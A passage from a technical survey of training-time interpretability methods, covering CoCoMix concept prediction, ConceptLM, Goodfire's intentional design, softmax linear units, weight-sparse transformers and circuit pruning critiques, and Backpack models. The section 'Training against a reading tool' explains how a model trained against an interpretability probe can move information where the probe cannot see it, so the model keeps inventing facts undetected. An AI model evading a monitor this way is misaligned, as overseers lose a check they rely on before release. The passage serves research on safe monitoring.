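Tack and colleagues trained CoCoMix models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. They compared these with ordinary models that had the same number of layers but were slightly wider, so that the parameter counts matched. The largest CoCoMix model reached the ordinary model's final perplexity with about 43 billion (21.5 percent) fewer training tokens.

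This saves training text, but probably not computation. In the largest model, 18 of the 24 layers process twice as many vectors as usual, which by a rough count takes 1.6 times the computation per token. Even a run that stopped 21.5 percent earlier would therefore use more computation than an ordinary one, before counting the computation needed to run GPT-2 over the training data. Tack and colleagues acknowledge that CoCoMix uses more computation than ordinary training. To test whether computation alone explained the gain, they gave a 69-million-parameter baseline "pause tokens", learned filler vectors inserted at the same layer. CoCoMix still did better, so the concept vectors carry useful information.

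They also compared CoCoMix with knowledge distillation, which trains a new model to match an older model's next-token probabilities. These runs used 20 billion tokens. The figures are average perplexities on three collections of text, where lower is better:

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Distillation from GPT-2 | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 61.8 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| 386 million | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
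| 1.38 billion | 18.6 | 18.5 | 18.1 |

Accuracy on five standard tests was 0.2 to 1.0 points higher than with ordinary training. It is a little surprising that a model can learn anything from one a tenth of its size. Distillation trains the larger model to match GPT-2's worse predictions, whereas CoCoMix trains it only to recognise the concepts GPT-2 was representing, so it can still learn to use them better than GPT-2 does.

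Experiments on the smallest model compared variants of the method. Selecting labels by score instead of activity improved token efficiency by 17.5 percent. The concept loss alone helped modestly, inserting the vectors alone did little, and combining the two worked best. The model performed worse when trained to predict GPT-2's whole hidden state instead of the SAE's features. This is some evidence that SAE features are good units for training, but the comparison lacks the control Korznikov and colleagues later recommended, an SAE whose directions stay close to random.

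### Is the new model easier to understand?

Tack and colleagues say CoCoMix makes models more interpretable and easier to steer. Their evidence is a handful of sample texts. They multiplied the logit of a chosen concept in the 386-million-parameter model by values between −10 and 10, and amplified the same feature in GPT-2 for comparison. Given "The best platform for buying tickets is the", the CoCoMix model named Ticketmaster.com when they amplified a concept for website addresses, and mentioned a price of $25 when they amplified one for dollars.

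Other samples are less convincing. With the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a", amplifying the phone concept made GPT-2 write about Android devices, but the CoCoMix model wrote about a relational database. The paper presents this as a success. It doesn't score the outputs or test steering against simply asking for the concept, so its results can't be compared with those of AxBench. The better samples suggest that a concept means roughly the same thing in the new model as in GPT-2. If so, people could label one dictionary and reuse the labels for every model trained on it.

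The paper does not report two measurements that would be much more informative. One is how often the new model's predicted concepts match the extractor's labels on new text. The other is how much the next-token loss rises when we replace the concept vectors in a finished model with their average. The experiment that trained a model without the insertion shows how much the vectors help during training, not how much a trained model relies on them. Ordinary hidden states run alongside the concept vectors through every remaining layer, and the model could do most of its computation in them, so the coverage of the concepts is unknown.

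Even the information that does pass through the concepts may not match their names. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every entry of z leaves the concept loss unchanged. But it changes ĉ, because W multiplies the logits themselves. The next-token loss also trains M, so M could learn to use this shared offset to carry information unrelated to any concept. The model also passes on 32 concepts per token when only four have labels, so most of the entries it uses are ones that the concept loss was pushing down. Nobody has measured how much leakage results. CoCoMix has been shown to need less text, but the evidence that it is easier to interpret is so far limited to illustrations.

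### Inheriting the extractor's mistakes

A model trained this way learns GPT-2's concepts as one SAE divided them up. Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct can't become a label, and neither can a concept GPT-2 never learned. A model ten times larger will surely represent many such concepts, but they remain unlabeled in its hidden states. Training the SAE with a different random seed would also replace some of the labels, because some of the features it finds in GPT-2 don't reappear from run to run.

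Systematic errors in the labels will do more harm than random ones, which partly average out over billions of tokens. For example, if absorption has kept the extractor's "begins with L" feature from activating on "lion", the new model learns that exception along with the rule, and its predictions will mislead readers in the same places as the extractor's features did.

Many properties also have no single feature that could label them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAE features from an image model with people's annotations of bird photographs. Groups of features consistently captured the annotated attributes better than single features did. The search for a rare attribute, purple underparts, retrieved four images, none of which had it. If language features behave similarly, four separately chosen labels could split up a property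 that only a group of features captures.

The new model can at least limit the influence of some bad concepts. In the 386-million-parameter model, 5.8 percent of the concepts had weights in W close to zero, so they contributed almost nothing to the inserted vector. This protects predictions from useless labels, but it doesn't correct the names of the concepts the model does use.

### Concepts without an extractor

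Tack and colleagues suggested learning the concepts during pretraining, without a teacher model. ConceptLM, introduced by Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, does this. It defines a concept as the average of the model's hidden states over a group of four tokens. It splits this vector into segments and learns a codebook of 64 reference vectors for each segment. An extra module predicts the next group's concept as a weighted sum of codebook entries, and the model adds the prediction to the tokens' hidden states. The training loss combines the next-token loss, the distance between the predicted and actual concepts, and a term that keeps the codebooks close to the hidden states they summarise.

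In models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, ConceptLM matched the largest ordinary model with 76 percent of the tokens. Unlike CoCoMix, it also saves compute, because its extra module processes a sequence a quarter as long. Adding the concept module to an already trained model helped much less. After 9.6 billion further tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.6 on four benchmarks with the module and 47.5 without it.

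The same group then used the design from the start of a large training run. The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. It reached the final pretraining loss of OLMo-3-7B, the open model it builds on, after 51.3 percent of the tokens, partly because it is larger. In a shorter test, it reached nearly the same loss as an ordinary model with as many parameters, using 85 percent as much computation. Its average benchmark score was 2.45 points above OLMo's after pretraining, but only 0.59 points above after a second stage of training.

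So concept prediction has scaled well as a training method. But these concepts have no names, whereas CoCoMix began with features that people could label. The large model has 32 codebooks with 128 entries each, which allows about 10⁶⁷ combinations, and each prediction is a blend of entries rather than one combination. The main experiments measure loss, benchmark scores, adaptation and speed, but not whether a person can interpret the concepts.

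In the July 2026 paper that proposes concepts as a design axis, Shani warns that a model can operate on units larger than tokens without operating on human concepts. Shani wants developers to choose deliberately both the point at which concepts enter a model and their source, which can be the model's own representations, as in CoCoMix, or human-made resources such as knowledge graphs. Other training objectives use different sources. A 2025 method fine-tunes models to predict phrases of several tokens as units, and a method from a 2026 paper that Shani co-wrote gives different wordings of the same meaning a shared target. Shani reports that such objectives have improved robustness and agreement with human judgements.

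Including a concept in the training loss doesn't prove that the model encodes it. Shani points out that the field still lacks criteria for distinguishing a concept the model encodes from one that only correlates with the objective used to elicit it, and has no benchmark for comparing concept-based designs. One suggestion is to retrain these models from different random initializations and see which concepts reappear, as researchers already do with SAEs.

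### Goodfire's case for choosing what a model learns

CoCoMix uses features to add a training target. Thomas McGrath of Goodfire wants to use them to select what a model learns from each training example, which he calls intentional design in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (Goodfire, February 2026). Developers usually train a model, test it, and adjust the data if they dislike the result. McGrath compares the usual approach to steering a bus by its fogged-up rear-view mirror.

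The essay's example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also makes it always talk like a pirate. To see these effects separately, Goodfire computes the gradient at the hidden state, which shows how training would push that state, and takes the gradient's dot product with each SAE feature's direction. It then multiplies each result by the feature's activation and averages over the tokens. The resulting list of features for this text includes arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

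If someone then asks the model to stop talking like a pirate, a program can match the request to the feature labels and block that part of the lesson. McGrath imagines a language model doing this for every example, guided by written principles. The main benefit would be catching side effects that nobody thought to test for. McGrath concedes that developers could get the pirate result more simply, for instance by writing arithmetic examples without pirate speech. The essay doesn't spell out Goodfire's algorithm for blocking a lesson, and McGrath says current techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours. Features may also change meaning during training, leaving their labels out of date.

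Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea because it offers intentional design to its customers. The company announced intentional design along with a $150 million funding round, according to *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview by The Cognitive Revolution.

### Training against a reading tool

The general objection to all such plans is that optimising a model against an interpretability tool can make the tool less reliable. Suppose a probe detects made-up facts from the first number in a hidden state, and we add a penalty whenever the probe detects one. Training can lower the penalty by making the model invent fewer facts, or by moving the same information to the second number, which the probe doesn't measure. If the second change is easier, the model goes on inventing facts and the probe no longer detects them. We would then have lost a check that we might have used before release,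 which is why some researchers want to reserve interpretability for testing. McGrath acknowledges that naive versions of training on interpretability signals fail in this way.

McGrath replies that it depends on what we optimise. In the example, the gradient runs through the probe into the hidden states that the probe reads, so training can change them directly. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the model in training writes an answer, a frozen copy of the original model reads it, and a probe on the frozen copy gives the reward. The trained model can therefore affect the probe's reading only through the words it writes. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the trained model's own hidden states. The model could still, in principle, find wordings that mislead the frozen probe, but it has less room to do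 so than if it could change the hidden states the probe reads directly.

McGrath also suggests using different tools for training and testing. Faster ones, such as SAEs, would guide training, and slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, would test the model once before release. This helps only if the tools fail in different ways. Many current methods rely on the assumption that models store information as sparse combinations of directions, so several of them could fail together on a model that stores it differently. McGrath calls the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model.

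CoCoMix is on the safer side of this distinction because its labels come from GPT-2's hidden states, which the new model can't alter. Its loss also rewards the new model for predicting concepts, and never for leaving them out of its predictions. That could change if the labels excluded unsafe concepts, an extension Tack and colleagues propose. The model would then learn not to predict those concepts, but its ordinary hidden states could still represent them, and someone reading only the concept predictions would not see them.

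## Weight-sparse transformers: training with most connections removed

CoCoMix adds named variables to a model but leaves its other hidden states as hard to interpret as before. Another kind of training-time augmentation restricts how many neurons can be active together, or how many connections each neuron can have, without naming any variables in advance. This leaves fewer interactions to analyze after training.

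### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this at Anthropic by replacing the nonlinear function in the feed-forward blocks. A function like ReLU treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) makes the neurons in a block compete, because it multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of the softmax:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

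If four neurons receive (4, 0, 0, 0), their outputs are about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If they receive (1, 1, 1, 1), each output is only 0.25. A feature with its own neuron passes through nearly intact, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks. This creates pressure during training for features to align with individual neurons.

Three of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly and had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they accepted about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons and 35 percent of the ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42 and 33 percent. They rated only 60 neurons from each version, so that gap is about five neurons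 and could easily be chance.

SoLU by itself made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their spread, recovered the loss. With this step, SoLU models performed almost as well as ordinary ones and took almost no extra time to train. But normalisation can also undo SoLU's shrinking of a feature. Inputs of (4, 0, 4, 0) give SoLU outputs of about (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0), and inputs of (1, 0, 1, 0) give about (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0). Normalisation turns both outputs into (1, −1, 1, −1). A feature can therefore reach the next layer at full strength even if it was barely visible to the raters, who looked at the neurons before normalisation.

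There is some evidence that the models took advantage of this. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". In an informal test that was not blind, a researcher sorted about a thousand passages that activated it to various degrees, and found that unrelated passages were much more common among the weak activations after normalisation than before it. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, since they could now interpret many early-layer neurons that they couldn't before, such as one for the word "die" in German. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their rating method, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

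A stricter rule removes weak activations altogether. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward block has 8,192 neurons, and for each token the model keeps the 8 most active and sets the rest to zero. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of these neurons predicted with 87 percent accuracy when they would be active. Accuracy was 61 percent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 67 percent for one with the same number of neurons, so sparsity improved accuracy more than the extra width did. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the first ordinary model to reach the same loss.

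Because this model's units are known, it can also be used to test the tools that analysts use on ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one of its layers and compared the directions they found with the true ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder. They gave both methods the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for an ordinary model.

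### Keeping one weight in a thousand

In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao of OpenAI points out that a neuron that is rarely active can still have thousands of connections. Gao argues that setting most weights to zero is the most straightforward way to ensure that the parts of a model interact sparsely.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers much like GPT-2 on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. After every optimiser step, their program keeps the entries of each weight matrix with the largest absolute values, up to a limit, and sets the rest to zero. The optimiser still calculates updates for the zeroed weights, so training can keep changing which connections exist. Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.90, −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01,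 and the limit is two. The program keeps the first two and sets the others to zero. If the next step moves the second weight to −0.02 and the third from 0 to 0.03, the program keeps the third instead of the second.

The limit on nonzero weights starts at the full number of weights and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. It applies to the token vectors and bias terms as well as the layers. The team also allows only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. The one dense part is a table that scores the next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to read, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

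The limit on connections makes superposition harder. If a model spreads a concept over fifty entries of the hidden state, every neuron that uses the concept needs fifty connections to read it properly. When each neuron has only a few connections, it is much more efficient to store the concept in one entry, called a channel, which a neuron can read with one connection.

### Pruning to the smallest circuit

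Even in a sparse model, the parts aren't labelled with what they do, and most are irrelevant to any one behaviour. Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 small tasks that require the model to choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

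For each task, they search for the smallest circuit that can still do it. They treat the model as a network of nodes, which are neurons, attention channels, and the places where a block reads from or writes to a channel of the hidden state. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node i gets a number τ_i. If τ_i is positive the node works normally, and if it is negative the program freezes the node at its average activation over the training text. The program then adjusts these numbers to minimise

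task loss + k × (number of nodes kept),

where k sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. The model's own weights stay fixed. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, since a small change in τ_i usually changes nothing, so the program uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. Unlike the nodes of an attribution graph, the same nodes have to serve for every prompt in the task.

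### How the model closes a string

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two neurons in the first feed-forward block. One is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other records the type of mark, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the last token. A positive value raises the logit for a double closing mark, and a negative value raises the logit for a single one.

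Suppose the code so far is `print("hello` and the detector has an invented value of 5 on the opening mark and 0 on four other tokens. Softmax then gives the opening mark e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4), or about 97 percent of the attention. The type value is +1 for a double mark, so the head writes about +0.97 at the last token, and the model closes the string with a double mark. If the opening mark were single, the type value would be −1 and the head would write about −0.97.

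The circuit still works when every other node is frozen, and the full model fails at the task when the circuit is deleted. Only 41 edges connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person could conceivably have found this mechanism without starting from the task. On ordinary training text, some of the nodes responded to the same thing as in the task, and others had additional uses.

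### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

In another task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its mechanism here is less obvious and a bit clumsy. The vector for an opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head then attends about equally to all the tokens so far, so it writes the detector's average activation over the text to the last token. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A later head promotes two closing brackets only if the average is high enough.

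Because the model takes an average instead of a count, the answer should depend on how much other text there is. In this invented example, the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Unclosed brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets |
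| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | two brackets (wrong) |

Both failures occurred in the real model. It often closed long nested lists with a single bracket, even before pruning, and the researchers could make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting stray brackets in a comment. Ordinary dense models of similar capability also made the mistake on long nested lists. This is unusually good evidence, because predicting new results is the highest of Shi and colleagues' six levels and few explanations of language models have reached it.

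The circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotation marks. Its main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task. They found only a partial account of how the model tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. In that account, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines the variable, and another later uses the name to look up the type.

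Each of these three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team chose them because they looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

### Smaller circuits for a great deal more compute

Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed shrank the circuits further, but made the model worse at predicting code.

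Widening a model without changing its number of nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. This makes sense because a wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron ends up with fewer. Training on more text also improved predictions, but it generally made the pruned circuits larger.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the fast units in an AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers and run no faster when scattered numbers are zero. On Nvidia's H100, the slower units that can skip scattered zeros have about a sixteenth of the throughput. Gao and colleagues expect better software to close some of the gap, but they think it is impossible for sparse models to catch up with dense ones. They therefore don't expect anyone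 to train a frontier model this way. Their most ambitious suggestion is a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

The team could not scale weight-sparse transformers beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and a year later the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described this as an open problem. SoLU, by comparison, was scaled to 50 billion parameters with almost no loss in performance, although at that size it did little to make the model more interpretable.

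In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over a few nodes that also have other functions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), a newsletter from the website Neuronpedia, presents a public browser for OpenAI's model. The browser labels each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as Cammarata does for ordinary models, because they mean different things. For example, one neuron is strongly positive on the keyword "for" and strongly negative on "sorted".

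### Bridges to an ordinary model

Sparse models might still help explain dense ones even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, connecting the two with what they call bridges. Before each attention and feed-forward block, a bridge uses an encoder f to convert the dense model's hidden state into one for the sparse model, and a decoder g to convert in the other direction.

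Besides the next-token loss, the training loss has three parts. The first penalises inaccurate translations, meaning any difference between f(h_dense) and h_sparse, or between g(h_sparse) and h_dense. For the second, the dense model runs up to some layer, and the sparse model finishes the computation from the translated hidden state. For the third, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. Both the second and third parts penalise any difference between the final probabilities and those of the dense model running alone. The sparse model therefore has to do roughly the same computation as the dense model at the same depth, rather than only produce the same outputs.

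A bridge is much like a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose features are the channels of the sparse model. It adds a small, explicit set of connections between those features from layer to layer, which an SAE lacks and a transcoder can only approximate.

To test the bridges, the team found a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. They measured how its activation differs between a string in double marks and the same string in single marks, translated this difference through the bridge, and added it to the dense model's hidden state. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit made it more likely to end a line beginning with "return" with a colon, as it would a line beginning with "while", though the probability rose less steeply.

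These results come from two hand-picked channels and one four-layer dense model, so they are weak evidence of how much of the dense model the sparse one reproduces. The team suggests training a bridged sparse model only on the text that matters most for safety, such as examples of deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than covering everything a large model can do. Leo Gao has written that interpretable pretraining is not the framing that excites him most. He considers it a downside that the team accepts because it makes the circuits clean.

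### Drori's doubts about pruning

The claim that the circuits are small depends on the pruning program, which searches for any set of nodes that gets a low task loss. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, retrained such models on simple English stories and tested whether the models actually used the circuits that pruning found. Drori mostly reproduced the main result. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks about pronouns, and two of the three did on a task about question marks. The circuits also looked sensible, but four experiments suggest that they can misdescribe the model.

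In one test, Drori invented a nonsensical task in which the right answer was "when" after "when rita went to the woods" and "is" after the same words about Leo. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. The original model had surely never learned the nonsense rule, so pruning must have created it by selectively deleting parts of the model.

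This can happen because deleting nodes removes their contributions from the total. Suppose three nodes contribute 3, 1 and −6 to a nonsense answer's lead over its rival. In the full model, the nonsense answer trails by 2. If we delete only the third node, it leads by 4, and the other two nodes look like a circuit for producing it.

Pruning also changed how particular parts worked. Before pruning, an attention head in one model found the name in a sentence by attending to it. The pruned circuit instead attended equally to every word and relied on channels that happened to be active only on names. In another pruned circuit, a node distinguished questions from statements, though it had not done so in the original model.

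The most worrying experiment used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In Drori's pruning prompts, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by using the first name's gender, which is the correct rule, or the opposite of the second name's gender. The original model was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so an analyst who pruned the model only once could easily have inferred the wrong rule.

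Normalisation is part of the cause, as it was with SoLU. If a node contributes 1 to a hidden state of length 10, normalisation reduces its contribution to 0.1. If deleting most of the other nodes reduces the length to 2, the same contribution becomes 0.5. When Drori held the divisors at their original values, the circuits had to be much larger. On prompts with matching genders, they then did better in one model and worse in another, so fixing the divisors does not completely solve the problem.

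Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI froze them at their averages. Drori concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Drori's experiments also used two-layer models. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that gives supposedly irrelevant nodes values from unrelated text instead of their averages.

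The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the bracket counter, because the unpruned model failed on long lists as predicted. The sixteenfold difference is less certain, because it is between the smallest circuits the program could find, and nobody has yet shown that it remains under a method that requires circuits to be faithful. Drori stresses that the results are evidence against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights.

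A reply to the post proposes a better method, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail. After the analyst chooses which nodes to keep, the adversary chooses which of the others to delete and which to restore. In the example above, it would restore the node that contributes −6, and the nonsense circuit would fail. The adversary has to make the same choice for every prompt in a batch, since otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

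### Explaining one weight at a time

In their July 2026 study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim avoid pruning by examining what a single weight does across all of a model's training text. They have a language model write a short Python function that describes when a given weight matters, then test the description by experiment.

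The program first sets the weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads these places and writes about 100 candidate functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". For each function, the program restores the weight only where the function is true and calculates

recovery = (loss without the weight − loss with the weight partly restored) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

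It then does the reverse, restoring the weight only where the function is false, and calls the result the inverse. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. If restoring the weight where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it where the function is false lowers the loss only to 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A function that is true on a random 40 percent of tokens would score about 0.4. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true on at most half of the tokens.

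A weight can still score well by chance, because the effect of one weight is tiny. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each weight again on ten separate samples of new text and counted it as robustly interpretable only if they could be confident that it scored better than an uninterpretable weight. Of the nonzero weights they sampled, 15 percent met this standard in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 percent in one of Drori's sparse models. Only 1.5 percent did in Drori's dense model, and 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on general text.

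The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the sparse models, 12 to 31 percent, and the ICML version gives 17 to 35 percent, against 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. The higher ranges probably count every weight whose description passed on a single new sample, whether or not it would pass on another. This inflates the dense models' rates most. In the sparse models, 85 to 90 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between weights, but in Pythia only 47 percent did, and the rest depended on which text the program used. Replacing the language model that writes the descriptions can also change the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same with each of the four language models tested, so the order is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

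The descriptions can also show structure that a neuron's label misses. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and different ones among its nine nonzero input weights handle numbers with one, two and three digits. However, the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Some weights may also have a simple role that a short function can't express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The same weight scored 0.83 when the function could also use up to eight earlier tokens.

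## Backpack models: predictions as sums of word senses

In a weight-sparse transformer, we can follow a neuron's few connections, but later layers still transform the neuron's output before it reaches the logits. A Backpack language model is built so that its readable parts feed directly into the logits. In *Backpack Language Models* (2023), Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues gave every token in the vocabulary a fixed set of vectors, called senses, and computed each prediction as a weighted sum of the senses of the tokens so far.

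### How the sum works

Each token has k sense vectors, usually 16, and they are the same wherever the token appears. At position i, the model computes

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

logits = Eᵀ o_i,

where C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of token x_j, α_ℓij is its weight, and E is the matrix of token vectors. The first sum runs over all the tokens up to position i, and the second over the k senses of each. An ordinary transformer reads the text and computes the weights. They are never negative, and for each sense number they add up to one over the text so far. The older word2vec method, which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, is the special case of one sense per word and equal weights.

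In an invented example, the word "science" has two senses, which contribute these amounts to three logits at full weight:

| | "fiction" | "settled" | "experiments" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense A | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sense B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose that after "She writes science", the transformer gives sense A a weight of 0.8 and sense B a weight of 0.1. "Science" then adds 0.8 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.9 to the logit of "fiction" and −0.4 to that of "settled". After "Most people think the science is", the weights might be 0.1 and 0.7, so the two senses would add −0.2 to "fiction" and 2.7 to "settled". The other words in the text also contribute to these logits.

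Context changes a sense's weight but not which words it favours. If we delete sense B, the logit of "settled" falls by 0.4 in the first sentence and 2.8 in the second, and the logit of "fiction" rises by a quarter as much each time. We can calculate these changes from the weight alone. In the second sentence, the odds of "settled" against "experiments" fall by a factor of e^2.8, or about 16, whatever the other words contribute.

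The effect of deleting a sense is predictable because the transformer that computes the weights takes the ordinary token vectors as input, not the senses, so the weights on a given text stay the same. Edits to an ordinary transformer's hidden states have no such guarantee. Even in a Backpack, the effect is exactly predictable only for the next token, because once the edited model generates a different word, the later weights are computed from a different text.

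### Comparison with a transformer the size of GPT-2

Hewitt and colleagues trained their largest Backpack and an ordinary transformer on 52 billion tokens of web text, about five passes through the collection.

| | Backpack | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 170 million | 124 million |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Predicting a word from distant context | 37.5% | 34.9% |
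| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| Time to process one batch | 0.36 s | 0.26 s |

The Backpack contains a transformer the same size as the standalone one it was compared with, plus 46 million parameters for the senses. It matched the standalone transformer's loss with 37 percent more parameters and about 1.4 times the running time. The researchers did not train a transformer with the Backpack's full 170 million parameters, which would probably have had a lower loss than either model.

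A Backpack predicts much worse with one sense per token than with several. In shorter training runs with a smaller Backpack, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense, 29.3 with four, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. But each added sense gives people more to read.

### What the senses encode

To interpret a sense, the researchers multiplied it by the output matrix and listed the words whose scores it raised most. One sense of "science" raises the scores of "fiction" and "denial", another "religion", another "settled", and another "experiments". These senses are closer to different ways a word helps predict other words than to dictionary meanings.

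Senses with the same number tend to have similar effects across different words. Sense 12 promotes related words, such as "delicious" for "tasty". Sense 3 promotes likely continuations, such as "rate" for "interest", and sense 14 promotes the objects of verbs, such as "bridges" for "build". The effects may be similar because one small network generates all the senses from the token vectors.

The researchers also checked whether words that people rate as similar have similar senses. On a list of verb pairs, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.50 for sense 14, compared with 0.37 for the word vectors of GPT-J, a model 35 times larger. Sense 12 had a higher correlation than GPT-J's vectors on three of four lists. The published comparison includes only two of the 16 senses individually, presumably the best ones, but these two clearly contain a lot of information about word meaning.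 The lists of top words show only part of each sense, because every sense scores every word in the vocabulary.

### Changing topics and pronouns

To make the model write about a topic such as sports, Hewitt and colleagues raised the weights of the senses that most promote the topic's name, by up to 3.3 times, and lowered them again as the topic appeared in the text. At the strongest setting, a classifier judged 35 percent of the texts to be on topic, up from 7 percent. The texts' score for resemblance to human writing, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.83. An older method that adjusts a transformer's hidden states while it writes got 38 percent on topic, but its resemblance score fell to 0.41. The study didn't compare either method with asking the model to write about the topic. Asking worked best in AxBench, but models this small can't reliably follow such requests.

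The researchers also noticed that sense 10 of many profession words contained a gender stereotype. For "nurse", it raises the score of "She" and lowers that of "his", and for "developer" it strongly lowers "she". To measure bias, they used prompts such as "My CEO said that" and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Deleting sense 10 of the profession word lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning the amount removed for each profession lowered it to 2.16. A comparable edit to the transformer's word vectors lowered its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

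This edit shows a readable part doing what its label suggests, but much of the bias remained. Other senses of the profession word may contribute to the remaining bias. The transformer also still receives "nurse" as input, so it can give more weight to those senses of the other words that favour "she".

### Chinese, one character at a time

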